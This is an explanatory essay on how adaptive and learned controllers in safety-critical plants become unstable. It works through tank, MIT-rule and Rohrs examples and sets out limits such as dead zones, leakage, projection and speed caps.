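# Constraining adaptive and learned controllers in safety-critical control systems

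## Feedback loops, adaptation and the layers of plant control

A control system holds a physical quantity, such as the temperature of a tank, the pitch of an aircraft or the frequency of a power grid, near a chosen value. Engineers call the physical system the plant, and the device or program that sends it commands the controller. A classical controller has fixed settings, which an engineer works out from a model of the plant. An adaptive controller uses measurements to change its own settings while it runs. A learned controller gets its settings by training on data or in simulation. Adaptive and learned controllers can cope with poorly modelled plants, but they can also behave in ways that nobody analysed beforehand. Where a mistake could bring down an aircraft or black out a region, engineers therefore limit how fast the settings may change, how often one controller may replace another,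 and what commands may reach the plant. Choosing these limits requires some feedback theory.

### One tank, with and without feedback

Åström and Murray (2008), in *Feedback Systems*, define feedback as a connection between two systems in which each influences the other. Cause-and-effect reasoning about such systems is circular, so intuition is unreliable and engineers use calculations instead. A plant and its controller connected in this way form a closed loop.

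Take a tank of liquid that should stay at 60 °C. Let x be the number of degrees by which it is too warm, and let u be the change in the heater's command from the level that normally holds 60. A simple model is

dx/dt = −ax + bu

The first term is the tank's tendency to drift back, and the second is the effect of the heater. Suppose a = 0.1 per minute and b = 1, so one unit of command changes the temperature by one degree per minute. If nobody adjusts the heater, an excess of 8 degrees shrinks as 8e^(−0.1t), and 4.9 degrees remain after five minutes.

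Now add a controller that turns the heater down in proportion to the excess: u = −kx, with k = 0.4. The number k is the controller's gain. Substituting it into the model gives

dx/dt = −(a + bk)x = −0.5x

After five minutes only 0.7 degrees remain. The tank, liquid and heater are unchanged, but the decay rate is five times as high. Engineers call the rate constant with its minus sign the system's pole, here −0.1 without feedback and −0.5 with it. The textbook chapter *The Dynamics of Feedback Systems* explains that feedback usually moves the poles as well as making a system less sensitive to variations in its parts.

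Feedback makes the tank less sensitive to disturbances. If cold water leaks in and cools it by half a degree per minute, the tank settles 5 degrees too cold without feedback (0.5 divided by 0.1) and 1 degree too cold with feedback.

Feedback can also stabilise a plant that is unstable on its own. If a reaction in the tank gives off more heat as it warms, a may be −0.1, and an excess doubles about every seven minutes. The same gain of 0.4 turns that growth into decay at 0.3 per minute. Åström and Murray describe the Wright brothers' Flyer as unstable but manoeuvrable. The pilot had to keep adjusting the rudder and would have crashed if he had let go of the stick. Sperry's gyroscopic autopilot, which won a prize in Paris in 1914 for the safest aeroplane, made such corrections automatically.

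### What stability means, and how delay destroys it

An equilibrium is a state in which the plant would remain if nothing disturbed it. It is stable if a plant that starts near it stays near it, and asymptotically stable if the plant also eventually returns to it. In a linear system, the rates of change are proportional to the state, and the motion is a sum of terms that grow or shrink as e^(λt), where the numbers λ (the eigenvalues) may be complex. The system is asymptotically stable if and only if every λ has a negative real part. An imaginary part makes the term oscillate as it grows or shrinks.

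This test favors a very high gain for the tank, because the decay rate a + bk rises with k and the model puts no upper limit on k. The model leaves out the time heat takes to get from the heater to the thermometer.

*The shower equation* (Budd, 2021) describes an everyday case of delayed feedback. A bather turns the tap but feels the result only after the water has come through the pipes, so each correction responds to a temperature that is already out of date. If x is the difference from the desired temperature, K the strength of the correction and τ the delay, then dx/dt = −K x(t − τ), and the behaviour depends on the product Kτ. Below 1/e, about 0.37, the temperature settles smoothly. Between 1/e and π/2, about 1.57, it overshoots and swings but still settles, and above π/2 the swings grow.

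The lecture notes *Delay equations in biology* derive the upper figure by trying a solution e^(λt). On the border between decay and growth, λ is purely imaginary, so λτ can be written as iω. The equation then splits into ω cos ω = 0 and ω sin ω = Kτ. The smallest positive solution of the first is ω = π/2, and the second then gives Kτ = π/2. The notes also state a theorem of Hayes that covers plants that, like the tank, have some decay of their own.

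With a two-minute delay in the tank, Hayes's theorem puts the stability limit at a gain of about 0.85. At a gain of 0.4, the temperature swings past 60 and back, and each swing is a little over a quarter the size of the one before. At 0.85, it oscillates indefinitely with a period of about seven and a half minutes. Above 0.85, the oscillation grows until the heater reaches its limits or something breaks. A longer delay lowers the stability limit, so a gain of 0.4 becomes unstable once the delay passes 4.7 minutes.

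A designer using the model without delay would have judged all of these gains stable. Engineers call such omissions unmodelled dynamics. Typical examples are delays, sluggish valves and the bending of an aircraft's wing. They mostly matter at high frequency, where a high-gain controller is most active.

### Fixed, adaptive, switched and learned controllers

A good fixed controller tolerates a great deal of variation in the plant. Åström and Murray show a cruise control taking a car from 25 to 30 metres per second. With the same settings, the car reaches the new speed in about five seconds for every mass they try between 1,000 and 3,000 kilograms. Adaptation is justified only where the plant varies more than a fixed design can cover, or where nobody knows in advance how it will vary. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, give the field's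 goal as real-time control of uncertain systems "through adaptation and learning", and trace seven decades of work on it.

For the tank, one of the simplest adaptive controllers keeps the rule u = −kx but lets k rise for as long as there is an error:

dk/dt = γx²

The constant γ is the adaptation gain, which sets how fast the parameter changes for a given error. This controller has two feedback loops. One runs from temperature to heater, and the other runs from temperature to the first loop's gain.

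Another way to deal with an uncertain plant is to design several fixed controllers beforehand, perhaps one for a full tank and one for a nearly empty one. A piece of logic called a supervisor then selects the active controller based on the measurements. No parameter drifts, but the control law changes abruptly at each switch.

A neural network that is trained on data and then frozen is a fixed controller, because the same measurements always produce the same command. Unlike the cruise control, it was not derived from a model, so its behaviour on inputs that differ from the training data is uncertain. It also will not adapt if the plant changes. A network that keeps learning during operation is an adaptive controller with thousands or millions of adjustable parameters, whereas the tank example has one. In both cases, engineers often keep an ordinary fixed controller as the baseline and let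 the network only add a correction to that controller's command. Below, "learned component" means the trained part, whether or not it is frozen.

### Lyapunov functions

Once the gain varies, the eigenvalue test can no longer establish whether the system is stable, because the equations are no longer linear (k multiplies x, and both vary). Most proofs about adaptive control instead use a method named after the Russian mathematician Lyapunov. The idea resembles predicting where a ball will stop in a bowl with friction. We can tell that it will stop at the bottom without computing its path, because its energy keeps falling and is lowest there. A Lyapunov function is any energy-like quantity that is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else nearby, and never increases as the system runs. If one exists, the equilibrium is stable. If the quantity strictly decreases everywhere except at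 the equilibrium, the system also settles there. A pendulum without friction is stable but doesn't settle, because its energy stays constant and it swings forever without running away or coming to rest.

For the tank with a fixed gain, V = x²/2 will do. Its rate of change is x times dx/dt, or −0.5x², which is negative whenever x is not zero. For the adaptive tank the function needs a second term for the gain:

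V = x²/2 + (b/2γ)(k − k*)²

Here k* is any gain large enough to stabilise the plant. Differentiating V and substituting the two equations cancels the terms containing k and leaves dV/dt = −(a + bk*)x². So the temperature error goes to zero and the gain stays bounded for any value of a, even a negative one. The proof is short and the designer doesn't need to know a, which explains much of the appeal of adaptive control.

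The proof also applies only to the model. If the adaptive tank starts at k = 0.4 and is upset by 8 degrees, the gain in the model settles at 0.46 with γ = 0.001 (in minutes and degrees) and at 1.14 with γ = 0.02. The proof covers both cases, but the second gain is well above 0.85, where the real tank, with its two-minute delay, starts to oscillate indefinitely.

### Three time scales

The example depends on three speeds in an adaptive system. The first is how fast the closed loop settles, which takes a few minutes for the tank. The second is the speed of identification, which means estimating the plant's parameters from measurements. This takes longer than settling because it requires enough data to establish how the plant responds before a change in that response can be detected. The third is how fast the plant itself changes, for example as scale builds up on the heater over months.

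Adaptive control is most manageable when the feedback loop responds fastest, identification runs more slowly, and the plant changes slowest. At any moment the loop then behaves almost like one with a fixed controller, which engineers know how to analyse. If identification runs as fast as the loop, the parameters move during transients, and ordinary settling alters the estimates as though the plant had changed. If the plant changes faster than identification can follow, the controller's tuning is always out of date.

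Adaptation would often be most useful in the cases that break this order. When an aircraft is damaged, its dynamics change in a fraction of a second, and the pilot cannot wait for a slow estimate of the new ones. Much of the argument over how tightly to limit adaptation is about such cases.

Collecting data for longer does not always help either. When the tank sits at exactly 60 °C with the heater at its normal level, x and u are both zero, and every value of a and b fits the data equally well. Identification needs signals that vary enough, a condition engineers call persistent excitation, but the purpose of good control is to keep those signals steady.

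### Where controllers sit in a plant

NIST, the US standards agency, describes how the many control loops at an industrial site are usually layered in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). At the bottom are field devices: sensors, which take measurements, and actuators such as valves, breakers and motors, which act on the process. Above them are local controllers, commonly programmable logic controllers (PLCs), which are small industrial computers that each run a few loops. Supervisory systems oversee the local controllers. A single site such as a refinery usually has a distributed control system, while assets spread over a pipeline or a grid have a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system. A SCADA control centre may collect field data every 5 or 60 seconds and send back new set points, the target values for the local loops. Cycle times across these layers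 range from milliseconds to minutes.

For the tank, a PLC reads the thermometer and drives the heater, and a supervisory program might change the set point to 58 degrees for the night. A learned component could sit at either level. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, report that some modern PLCs already run small pre-trained models. A network that drives the actuator directly is inside the fast loop, so any stability argument has to include it. A network that only chooses set points leaves the fixed local loop running underneath. It can still choose a bad set point, but if it acts every few minutes on a loop that settles in seconds, the time scales are separated with almost no extra design work.

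Many hazardous plants also have a safety instrumented system, a set of sensors, logic and actuators used only to bring the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset threshold. Engineers call this tripping the plant. Traditionally, this system is physically separate from the control system, so that a fault in one leaves the other working. NIST describes newer designs that combine the two, though the safety part must still meet the international standard IEC 61511.

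A trip that cuts the heater at 75 °C would protect the tank from a badly adapted gain, but the gain would still matter. The trip responds only to temperature, so it acts after the oscillation has grown to 15 degrees, and an unplanned shutdown is costly in a process meant to run continuously. Some plants, such as an aircraft in flight, have no safe state to trip to and must keep running under some controller.

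So engineers put limits on the controller as well. Limits on adaptation restrict how fast and how far the parameters can change, to prevent the failure seen in the adaptive tank, where the gain rises until the unmodelled dynamics make the loop unstable. Limits on switching keep each controller active for a minimum time, either at every switch or on average, because rapid switching can destabilise a plant even when every controller in the set is stable on its own. Limits on output cap the size or rate of change of a learned component's command, so that a wrong command cannot push the plant further than the baseline controller can bring it back.

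## How adaptive and learned controllers become unstable

The adaptive tank failed because its gain rose past what its delay would allow. Adaptive controllers can fail in several other ways, most of which surprised the engineers who first met them. Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, reviews methods that looked sound and then went unstable, and grants that practitioners had good reason to distrust the field. Because the causes differ, a limit that prevents one failure may not prevent another.

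### Adapting as fast as the plant moves

One of the oldest adaptive controllers uses the MIT rule, which engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology devised for aircraft in the late 1950s. It suits a plant whose timing the designer knows but whose strength is uncertain, such as an elevator that has more effect in thick air than in thin. Take a plant that obeys

d²y/dt² + a·dy/dt + by = kp·u

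Engineers write s for d/dt and shorten this to y = kp/(s² + as + b)·u. The fraction is the plant's transfer function. The designer doesn't know kp, but wants y to follow the output ym of a reference model with the same a and b and a chosen gain km. The controller sends u = θr, where r is the pilot's command and θ is adjustable. The right value of θ is km/kp.

The MIT rule moves θ in the direction that reduces the squared error. If e = y − ym, the slope of e²/2 with respect to θ is e times the sensitivity of y to θ, and that sensitivity is proportional to ym. So the rule is

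dθ/dt = −g·e·ym

where g is the adaptation gain. This calculation of the slope treats θ as a constant, which is reasonable only if θ moves slowly.

To find out how slowly, hold r at a constant R and let the model settle at ym = km·R/b. Differentiating the plant equation and substituting the rule gives a single equation for the error:

d³e/dt³ + a·d²e/dt² + b·de/dt + c·e = 0, with c = g·km·kp·R²/b

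On the border between decay and growth, e^(iωt) solves this equation, as in the shower problem. The imaginary part then requires ω² = b and the real part requires c = aω², so the border lies at c = ab. With b = 1, instability begins once g·km·kp·R² exceeds ab. (For other values of b, divide the left side by b, unless the update uses km·r in place of ym. In that case the condition holds as it stands.)

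Suppose a = 2, b = 1 and km = kp = 1, with time in seconds, and the designer picks g = 0.5. With a command of 1, the error dies away. With a command of 2, it oscillates indefinitely with a period of 6.3 seconds, and with a command of 3, each swing is 2.4 times the size of the one before. The controller's settings are the same in all three cases. In a linear loop with fixed settings, the size of a command has no effect on stability, but here its square multiplies the adaptation gain. This controller would therefore pass a test programme that used only gentle commands, then become unstable in the first violent manoeuvre. This partly explains why Anderson calls the rule's failure unpredictable.

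When g is small, θ approaches its correct value at a rate of about g·km·kp·R² per second. The plant's poles are both at −1 per second, so at the threshold, adaptation is nominally twice as fast as the plant.

Slow adaptation is easier to analyse because it allows a method called averaging. Annaswamy and Fradkov trace this method back to work on nonlinear oscillations in the 1930s. If a parameter moves slowly enough, the rapid variations in its update cancel over time, and only the average update affects where it goes. For the MIT rule with a sinusoidal command, this average is proportional to the cosine of the phase difference between plant and model. When the real plant lags the model by more than 90 degrees, the cosine is negative and θ moves steadily away from the right value. Reducing g only makes θ move away more slowly.

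### Bursting

A controller can also fail after a long period in which nothing happens. Suppose a computer corrects the tank's heater once a minute, and leave the delay aside. Let y be the number of degrees by which the tank is warmer than a room at 20 °C. Each minute the tank keeps about 0.9 of this excess and gains one degree per unit of heater command u:

y(next) = αy + βu, with α = 0.9 and β = 1

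An estimator works out α and β from the measurements. The controller uses these estimates to set its gain to k = (α − 0.5)/β, so that any deviation should halve every minute. With correct estimates, k is 0.4.

At a steady 60 °C, y stays at 40 and u at 4. The true values of α and β fit these numbers, but so do α = 0.98 and β = 0.2, since 0.98 × 40 + 0.2 × 4 is also 40. Data from a constant set point determine only the ratio (1 − α)/β, which is 0.1. Sensor noise can therefore make the two estimates drift along the line of pairs with this ratio, and the measurements don't correct the drift because every pair on the line fits them equally well.

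As the estimate of β falls from 1 to 0.5, the gain rises to 0.9 and the tank settles faster than before. When the estimate reaches 0.25, the gain is 1.9, and each deviation changes sign every minute without shrinking. When the estimate reaches 0.2, the deviation also grows 1.5 times larger each minute, so a tenth of a degree would become nearly 6 degrees in ten minutes.

This swing provides the information that the constant temperature lacked. According to the estimates, a deviation should halve, but the measured deviation is multiplied by −1.5. Only α = 0.9 and β = 1 fit both the swing and the steady level, so the estimates return to these true values and the gain returns to 0.4. The temperature settles, and the drift resumes. Engineers call this cycle bursting. An operator would see hours of excellent control interrupted by a swing with no visible cause.

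Varying the set point would keep the parameter estimates accurate but make control less steady. According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026), one achievement of adaptive control is that many controllers have strong tracking guarantees that do not need persistent excitation. Those guarantees are real, but a controller can track well while its parameter estimates are wrong, and bursting starts from that condition.

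### The Rohrs simulations

In both examples so far the controller had the right form of model. In the early 1980s Charles Rohrs, then a doctoral student at MIT, examined what happens when it does not. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, simulated a controller designed for the first-order plant 2/(s + 1). The plant in the simulation was

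2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

The second factor is fast and heavily damped, and designers routinely leave such dynamics out of their models. The reference model was 3/(s + 3). The control input was u = kr·r + ky·y, and each gain changed at a rate equal to minus the product of the error and the signal that the gain multiplies, with an adaptation gain of 1.

For the first-order plant, the correct gains would be kr = 1.5 and ky = −1. The runs began at kr = 1.14 and ky = −0.65, which give a stable loop if held fixed. The margin is wide, because the full plant with fixed gains starts to oscillate only when ky reaches about −17, according to the border calculation used for the MIT rule. It oscillates at 16.1 radians per second, the frequency at which the loop's output lags its input by exactly half a cycle.

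| Command r | Disturbance added to the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | none | no instability |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | unstable |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 8t | output settles, gains drift, then unstable |
| 0 | constant 3.0 | output settles, a gain drifts, then unstable |

The runs at 16.1 radians per second became unstable because of phase lag. The adaptation law multiplies the error by a signal, integrates the product, and multiplies the result by the same signal again. If the error and the signal are sinusoids of the same frequency, their product has a constant part, whose integral grows in proportion to time. The adaptation path therefore acts as an amplifier at that frequency, with a gain that keeps rising. At 16.1 radians per second, the loop lags by half a cycle, so the correction reinforces the error and the oscillation grows.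 At 8 radians per second, the lag is 133 degrees, and the command caused no instability. In the first run, the instability began while both gains were still well inside the range in which the loop is stable with fixed gains, so keeping them within that range would not have prevented it.

With a disturbance at 8 radians per second, the error never vanished and its product with the measured output had a nonzero average, so ky drifted until the fast dynamics made the loop unstable. The constant disturbance had the same effect. Rohrs and colleagues found no disturbance frequency that was safe when the command was constant. They also found that filtering the error does not help, since it only lowers the frequency at which a command causes instability.

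In the tank, this drift can be slow and hard to notice. At the slower setting, γ = 0.001, which looked safe after a single upset, the cold leak of half a degree per minute leaves a lasting error of x = 0.5/(0.1 + k) degrees. Because k rises at a rate of γx², it never stops rising. Integrating this rate gives about 16 hours for k to go from 0.4 to 0.85, where the delay makes the tank oscillate. Over those hours the error falls from 1 degree to about half a degree, so the operator sees steady improvement. Halving the leak quadruples the time but does not prevent the oscillation. Rohrs and colleagues report the same inverse-square relation between time and the size of the disturbance for their plant.

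### The dispute over what the simulations proved

An earlier MIT report with the same title, by Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), concluded that existing adaptive algorithms were not serious practical alternatives to other methods unless their reaction to disturbances and lasting errors could be fixed. The milder 1985 version accepts adaptive control where engineers can guarantee stability by other means, perhaps by switching to a known stable backup controller or by some other "safety net".

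Karl Johan Åström, in a commentary printed with the 1985 paper, accepted the simulations but preferred another explanation. A constant command provides only enough excitation to determine one parameter, and this controller adjusts two. Because the plant's steady gain is 2, any gains satisfying kr + ky = 0.5 hold the output at the command, and disturbances can push the gains along this line. The starting gains of 1.14 and −0.65 nearly satisfy the equation, and so do 17.5 and −17, where the loop is about to oscillate. In his explanation, the controller is bursting, except that the unmodeled dynamics keep it from recovering. A sinusoidal command that is large enough and low enough in frequency determines both gains and removes the problem. For systems that can't rely on such a command, Åström suggested following the principle "don't fit a model to bad data" by monitoring the excitation and either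 adding a test signal or switching adaptation off.

Rohrs and colleagues had partly anticipated this. The sinusoid at 16.1 radians per second that made their loop unstable counts as exciting by the usual measure. The excitation has to lie at frequencies where the model is accurate and be strong enough to outweigh the disturbances. Even then, they warned, the loop may tolerate only extremely small modelling errors.

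By this point the two sides held similar views, and Rohrs, Stein and Åström (1985) wrote a joint report, *A Practical Robustness Theorem for Adaptive Control*. Twenty years later, Anderson described the counterexample as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive algorithms, and treated it as one of several failures that can be explained and remedied. *Challenges of adaptive control* (2008) also lists it among the difficulties that researchers now understand, but adds that any algorithm may be given an unachievable objective if the plant is unknown. The first Rohrs run appears to be an example. At 16.1 radians per second, the reference model lags the command by 79 degrees and the plant lags by 180, and adjusting the two gains cannot change the plant's lag.

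The simulations show that the adaptation laws of the time, used exactly as published, could not be trusted on a real plant. The failures depended on adaptation that continued without limit regardless of data quality, so the simulations do not support the broader claim about adaptive control in general.

### A model that fits under one controller only

Anderson's list includes a failure that can occur even when the estimator has plenty of good data. A model identified while one controller is running may be valid only for that controller and similar ones. Two plants illustrate the point:

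1/(s + 1) and 1/((s + 1)(0.03s + 1)²)

Consider two plants. The first is a first-order lag with unit gain and a time constant of 1 second, and the second adds two further lags of 0.03 seconds each. After a step change in input, their outputs never differ by more than about 6 per cent of the final value. Under proportional feedback with a gain of 1, their dominant poles are at −2 and −2.14. An engineer would struggle to tell the two responses apart in a noisy plant. At a gain of 100, the first plant has its pole at −101 and settles almost at once, while the second oscillates six times a second with an amplitude that grows twelvefold every second.

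An adaptive controller running at a gain of 1 can fit a simple model very well, calculate that a gain of 100 would perform far better, and apply it. The estimate was accurate for the conditions under which the data were collected, but the new gain changes those conditions.

Two plants can also behave almost identically under one controller and very differently under another. The plant 1/(s + 1) is stable and 1/(s − 1) is unstable, but with a feedback gain of 100 their closed-loop poles are at −101 and −99, and the data hardly distinguish them. If the gain then drops to 0.5, the first loop still settles but the second diverges.

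Ramadan, Toler and Anitescu (2025), in *Floodgates up to contain the DeePC and limit extrapolation*, apply Rohrs's argument to controllers computed directly from recorded data, where the neglected part of the plant is its nonlinearity instead of its fast dynamics. They recorded 200 steps from a simulated plant while a simple feedback law kept it in a region where its nonlinear terms had little effect. A standard data-driven method, which assumes linear behaviour everywhere, then took over and drove the plant out of that region. The plant went unstable in all 100 repetitions, and the recorded data showed no sign of the problem in any of them. Ramadan and colleagues chose the plant to demonstrate this failure, so the result is weak evidence of how often it happens in practice.

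### Bounded signals and destructive peaks

Many theorems in adaptive control conclude that all signals stay bounded and that the error tends to zero. A controller can meet both conditions and still wreck the plant. Bursting is one example, since the bursts end by themselves. The tank with the heat-producing reaction (a = −0.1) is another, and is simple enough to solve exactly.

If the gain k starts at zero and the tank is 1 degree too warm, the excess grows until k reaches 0.1 and then shrinks. Dividing the equation for x by the equation for k and integrating shows that the square of the peak excess is 1 + 0.01/γ. The tank peaks at 3.3 degrees above its set point with γ = 0.001, and at 32 degrees above it, about forty minutes after the start, with γ = 0.00001. The Lyapunov proof correctly shows that the error goes to zero in both cases, but before it does, the tank with the smaller γ passes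 90 °C or its safety system shuts it down at 75 °C.

The loop in this example is unstable for a while before it becomes stable, and the theorem describes only its eventual behavior. The example also shows that slow adaptation is not always safer. A γ of 0.02 made the original tank oscillate, but on this unstable version a very small γ leaves the plant without adequate control for too long. Peaks matter most where damage is immediate. An airframe breaks at a certain load, however brief, and an X-15 with an adaptive controller broke up in flight in 1967.

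Some proofs do bound the peak, but they need more assumptions. *On Adaptive Control with Closed-loop Reference Models* (2013) studies controllers in which the error also corrects the reference model. This correction can reduce oscillation in the adapted parameters, but it may make the reference model itself peak. The paper bounds that peak explicitly by keeping the parameters inside a chosen set and tuning the adaptation gain and the model's correction gain together.

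### Neural controllers that learn in service

Most of these mechanisms also apply to neural networks, although a network has no single gain that an engineer can watch. In *Autonomous Neural Adaptive Control as a Self-Consistent Transfer Operator*, Galatolo and Lippi (2026) simulate three of these mechanisms on one small plant. The plant's state is a single number x, confined between −2 and 2, and a baseline controller pulls it towards zero. A compensator with four adjustable weights has to learn and cancel a cubic term that the baseline ignores.

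The speed of adaptation also has a threshold in this system. In each direction of weight space, one update multiplies the error in the weights by 1 − δλ, where δ is the learning rate (the network's adaptation gain) and λ measures how strongly the data excite that direction. If δλ exceeds 2, each correction overshoots by more than the original error. The largest λ in this system is almost exactly 1, so the threshold is a learning rate of 2.00. Between 2.00 and about 2.19, the weights flip back and forth from step to step while x stays within about 0.08 of zero, a ripple that an operator might ignore. Above 2.19, the weights change so much that the baseline can no longer hold x near zero, and x moves over the whole range.

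Galatolo and Lippi also reduced the random disturbance that keeps their plant moving, from 0.18 to 0.10. The time needed to learn the most weakly excited weights rose from about 2,300 steps to 78,000. After 40,000 steps, the compensator was accurate near zero but badly wrong more than 0.5 from zero. The same identification problem underlies bursting, but no burst occurred here because the noise never stops, so the weights eventually converge.

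Changing the baseline controller after training did the most damage. The compensator was trained alongside a baseline with a gain of 0.80, then used with one that had a gain of 0.25. It had learned, in part, to counteract the stronger baseline. With the weaker one, the combined system multiplied small deviations by 1.26 at each step, so x moved away from zero and settled near 1.42 or −1.42. Even perfect training with the stronger baseline would have given a factor of 1.35. A compensator trained with the weaker baseline from the start gave a stable factor of 0.79. Turning online learning back on, with stronger noise, eventually brought the mismatched system back to zero.

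Their plant has no hidden fast dynamics, so it cannot reproduce the Rohrs failure. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026), which is more relevant to that failure, treats the gap between a neural model and the true plant as unmodelled dynamics and proves stability if the gap stays below a threshold. A larger network may narrow the gap, but it can also lower the threshold, so a more accurate model does not necessarily make the loop safer. Drift can also occur in neural controllers. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) shows that the usual Lyapunov argument bounds the tracking error but does not rule out indefinite drift in the network's weights.

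Freezing a network after training does not guarantee stability either. Lippi (2026), in *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, trained a small network on gentle movements of a simulated exoskeleton joint, then froze it and tested it on large movements. The joint's motion diverged in 64 of 100 trials. In the other 36, the mean squared tracking error was 0.12, compared with 0.20 for the baseline controller alone. With online learning, the error was 0.004 when the size of each update was capped, but 19 with a fast learning rate and no cap, nearly a hundred times the baseline error. These results come from simulations of one joint, and the large movements were deliberately outside the training data.

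The failures call for different limits:

| Failure | Warning sign | Limit that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation as fast as the plant | Oscillation that appears with larger commands | Cap on the adaptation gain, scaled to the size of the signals |
| Bursting | Estimates that wander while the output is steady | Pausing adaptation when the data carry too little information |
| Drift under a lasting disturbance | Gains that keep growing while the error is small | Projection, or no adaptation to errors below a set size |
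| Excitation of unmodelled dynamics | Growing oscillation at high frequency | Limits on the frequencies in commands and in adaptation |
| Model valid under one controller only | None in the existing data | Small changes of controller, with a minimum time between them |
| Temporary instability | None in a proof of boundedness | Output bounds, a safety filter or a fallback controller |
| Network outside its training data | Plant state unlike any in the training set | Output bound on the learned component |

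## Limiting how fast and how far a controller adapts

To prevent these failures, a designer has to decide which values the adapted parameters may take, how fast they may change, and when learning should stop. These decisions depend on one another, since adapting slowly enough can make a large set of values safe, and the speed may not matter if the set is small enough. Setting either limit requires an estimate of the dynamics the model leaves out, so the designer starts with the worst case for delays, actuator lags and bending modes.

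### The update law and five changes to it

The basic law is the one in the Rohrs simulations. A gain k multiplies a signal φ, e is the plant's output minus the reference model's, and

dk/dt = −γeφ

Five changes to this law are common.

| Change | Law | What it guarantees | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | −γeφ/(1 + φ²) | Adaptation no longer speeds up with the square of the signals | Slower learning, and drift continues |
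| Dead zone | −γeφ when e exceeds d in size, otherwise 0 | No drift from disturbances that keep e below d | Errors up to d remain |
| Leakage | −γeφ − σk | Bounded parameters under bounded disturbances | Exact tracking, even without a disturbance |
| Projection | −γeφ, minus any outward motion at the edge of a chosen set | k stays in the set, whatever the error does | Nothing if the right value is inside the set, a permanent error if not |
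| Speed cap | −γeφ, clipped at ±v | A known top speed | The usual Lyapunov proof, whenever the cap is active |

Normalisation removes the MIT rule's sensitivity to large commands. The controller in the earlier example, with an adaptation gain of 0.5, became unstable once that gain times the square of the command passed 2. Dividing the update by 1 plus the square of the model's output keeps the corresponding number below 0.5 for every constant command, but it also halves the learning speed at a command of 1.

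A dead zone suits the tank with the cold leak, where a lasting error of 0.5/(0.1 + k) degrees kept the gain rising slowly. If learning stops when the error is below 0.8 degrees, the gain stops rising at 0.53, well short of the limit of 0.85. But the designer has to know how large the leak can get, because if it doubles, the same dead zone lets the gain reach 1.15.

Even a fading disturbance can make an adaptive gain drift. Nguyen's *Adaptive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems with Unmodeled Dynamics Revisited* gives an example for a first-order plant. The plant's state and the disturbance both die away, but so slowly that the gain passes −180 after 5,000 seconds and never settles. A dead zone of any size would eventually stop the drift.

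Leakage constantly pulls the gain towards zero. With γ and σ both at 0.001, the leaking tank settles at a gain of 0.57. But the pull continues even when the gain is right. In the tank with the heat-producing reaction, which needs a gain above 0.1, leakage reduces the gain to exactly 0.1 and leaves the temperature permanently 0.3 degrees off, even with no disturbance. Leakage towards a good design value does less harm than leakage towards zero.

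The leak strength, σ, is also hard to choose in advance. Hovakimyan, Cao and colleagues (2011), in *L1 Adaptive Control for Safety-Critical Systems*, added leakage to the Rohrs controller and repeated the run at 16.1 radians per second. The gains stayed bounded with σ = 0.2 but drifted to instability with σ = 0.1. Even at 0.2, the shape of the step response changed as the step grew from 1 to 3, so a test at one step size was a poor guide to the response at others.

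Nguyen reports how leakage affects tracking for an unstable first-order plant whose output should settle at the commanded value. For commands of 1 and 2, the output settled at 1.28 and 2.18 with ordinary leakage. A variant that multiplies the leak by the size of the error brought these to 1.00 and 1.97, but the output oscillated. Nguyen's own variant multiplies the leak by the square of the signal, which makes the loop behave almost linearly when adaptation is fast. With this variant, the output settled at 1.5 and 3, a 50 per cent error, but the loop tolerated a delay of 0.28 seconds, whereas the unmodified law failed at 0.002 seconds. A smaller leak would have improved tracking but reduced the delay the loop could tolerate.

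Projection offers the best guarantee relative to its drawbacks. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues use an inner set of parameter values and a slightly larger outer one. The adaptive law leaves the update unchanged within the inner set, progressively scales down its outward part between the two edges, and removes that part at the outer edge. If the right value lies inside, removing outward motion never takes k further from it, so the Lyapunov proof still works. The parameters stay bounded even if the error does not, which makes the loop a linear one with varying coefficients. Matsutani and colleagues prove that this loop stays bounded from any starting state if the unmodelled dynamics are small enough. The larger the parameter set, the smaller those dynamics must be.

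Their theorem doesn't cover the Rohrs plant because it assumes that the difference between the command and what the actuator delivers vanishes at high frequency. The Rohrs actuator stops responding at high frequency, so the difference becomes the whole command. They note that for pure delays the condition essentially requires a plant that is already stable.

A speed cap is the crudest of the five. The Lyapunov proof depends on the update canceling a particular term, and a clipped update is too small to do so. But the engineer knows the maximum adaptation speed without knowing anything about the signals. In Lippi's exoskeleton simulations, a cap on each update was one of the differences between the network that tracked well and the one whose error exploded.

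### Choosing the set on the Rohrs plant

The Rohrs plant, with its fast dynamics included and its feedback gain ky held fixed, obeys

d³y/dt³ + 31·d²y/dt² + 259·dy/dt + c·y = 0, with c = 229 − 458ky

when the command is zero. A third-order equation of this kind is stable when all its coefficients are positive and 31 × 259 exceeds c. The first condition gives ky < 0.5 and the second gives ky > −17.03. The reference model calls for ky = −1, so an engineer might set the projection limits at −15 and 0, which leaves some room at both ends.

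Every fixed gain in that interval gives a stable loop, but a varying gain may not. If ky alternates between −15 and 0, spending 0.15 seconds at each, solving the equation piece by piece shows that every 0.3-second cycle reverses the deviation and multiplies it by 1.34, so it grows 2.7-fold each second. A child pumps a swing in much the same way, by changing posture in time with the motion, since holding any one posture would not make the swing go higher.

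A narrower interval removes the problem. By the circle criterion, a test based on the plant's response to sinusoids, a gain confined between −K and 0 cannot destabilise a stable plant, however fast the gain changes, if the in-phase part of that response never falls below −1/K. For the Rohrs plant, this part is lowest at about 6 radians per second, where it is −0.158, so K can be 6.3. Projecting ky onto the interval from −6.3 to 0, and the command gain kr onto any finite interval, would have kept all five Rohrs runs bounded. They might still have tracked badly, because kr could have drifted to the edge of its interval.

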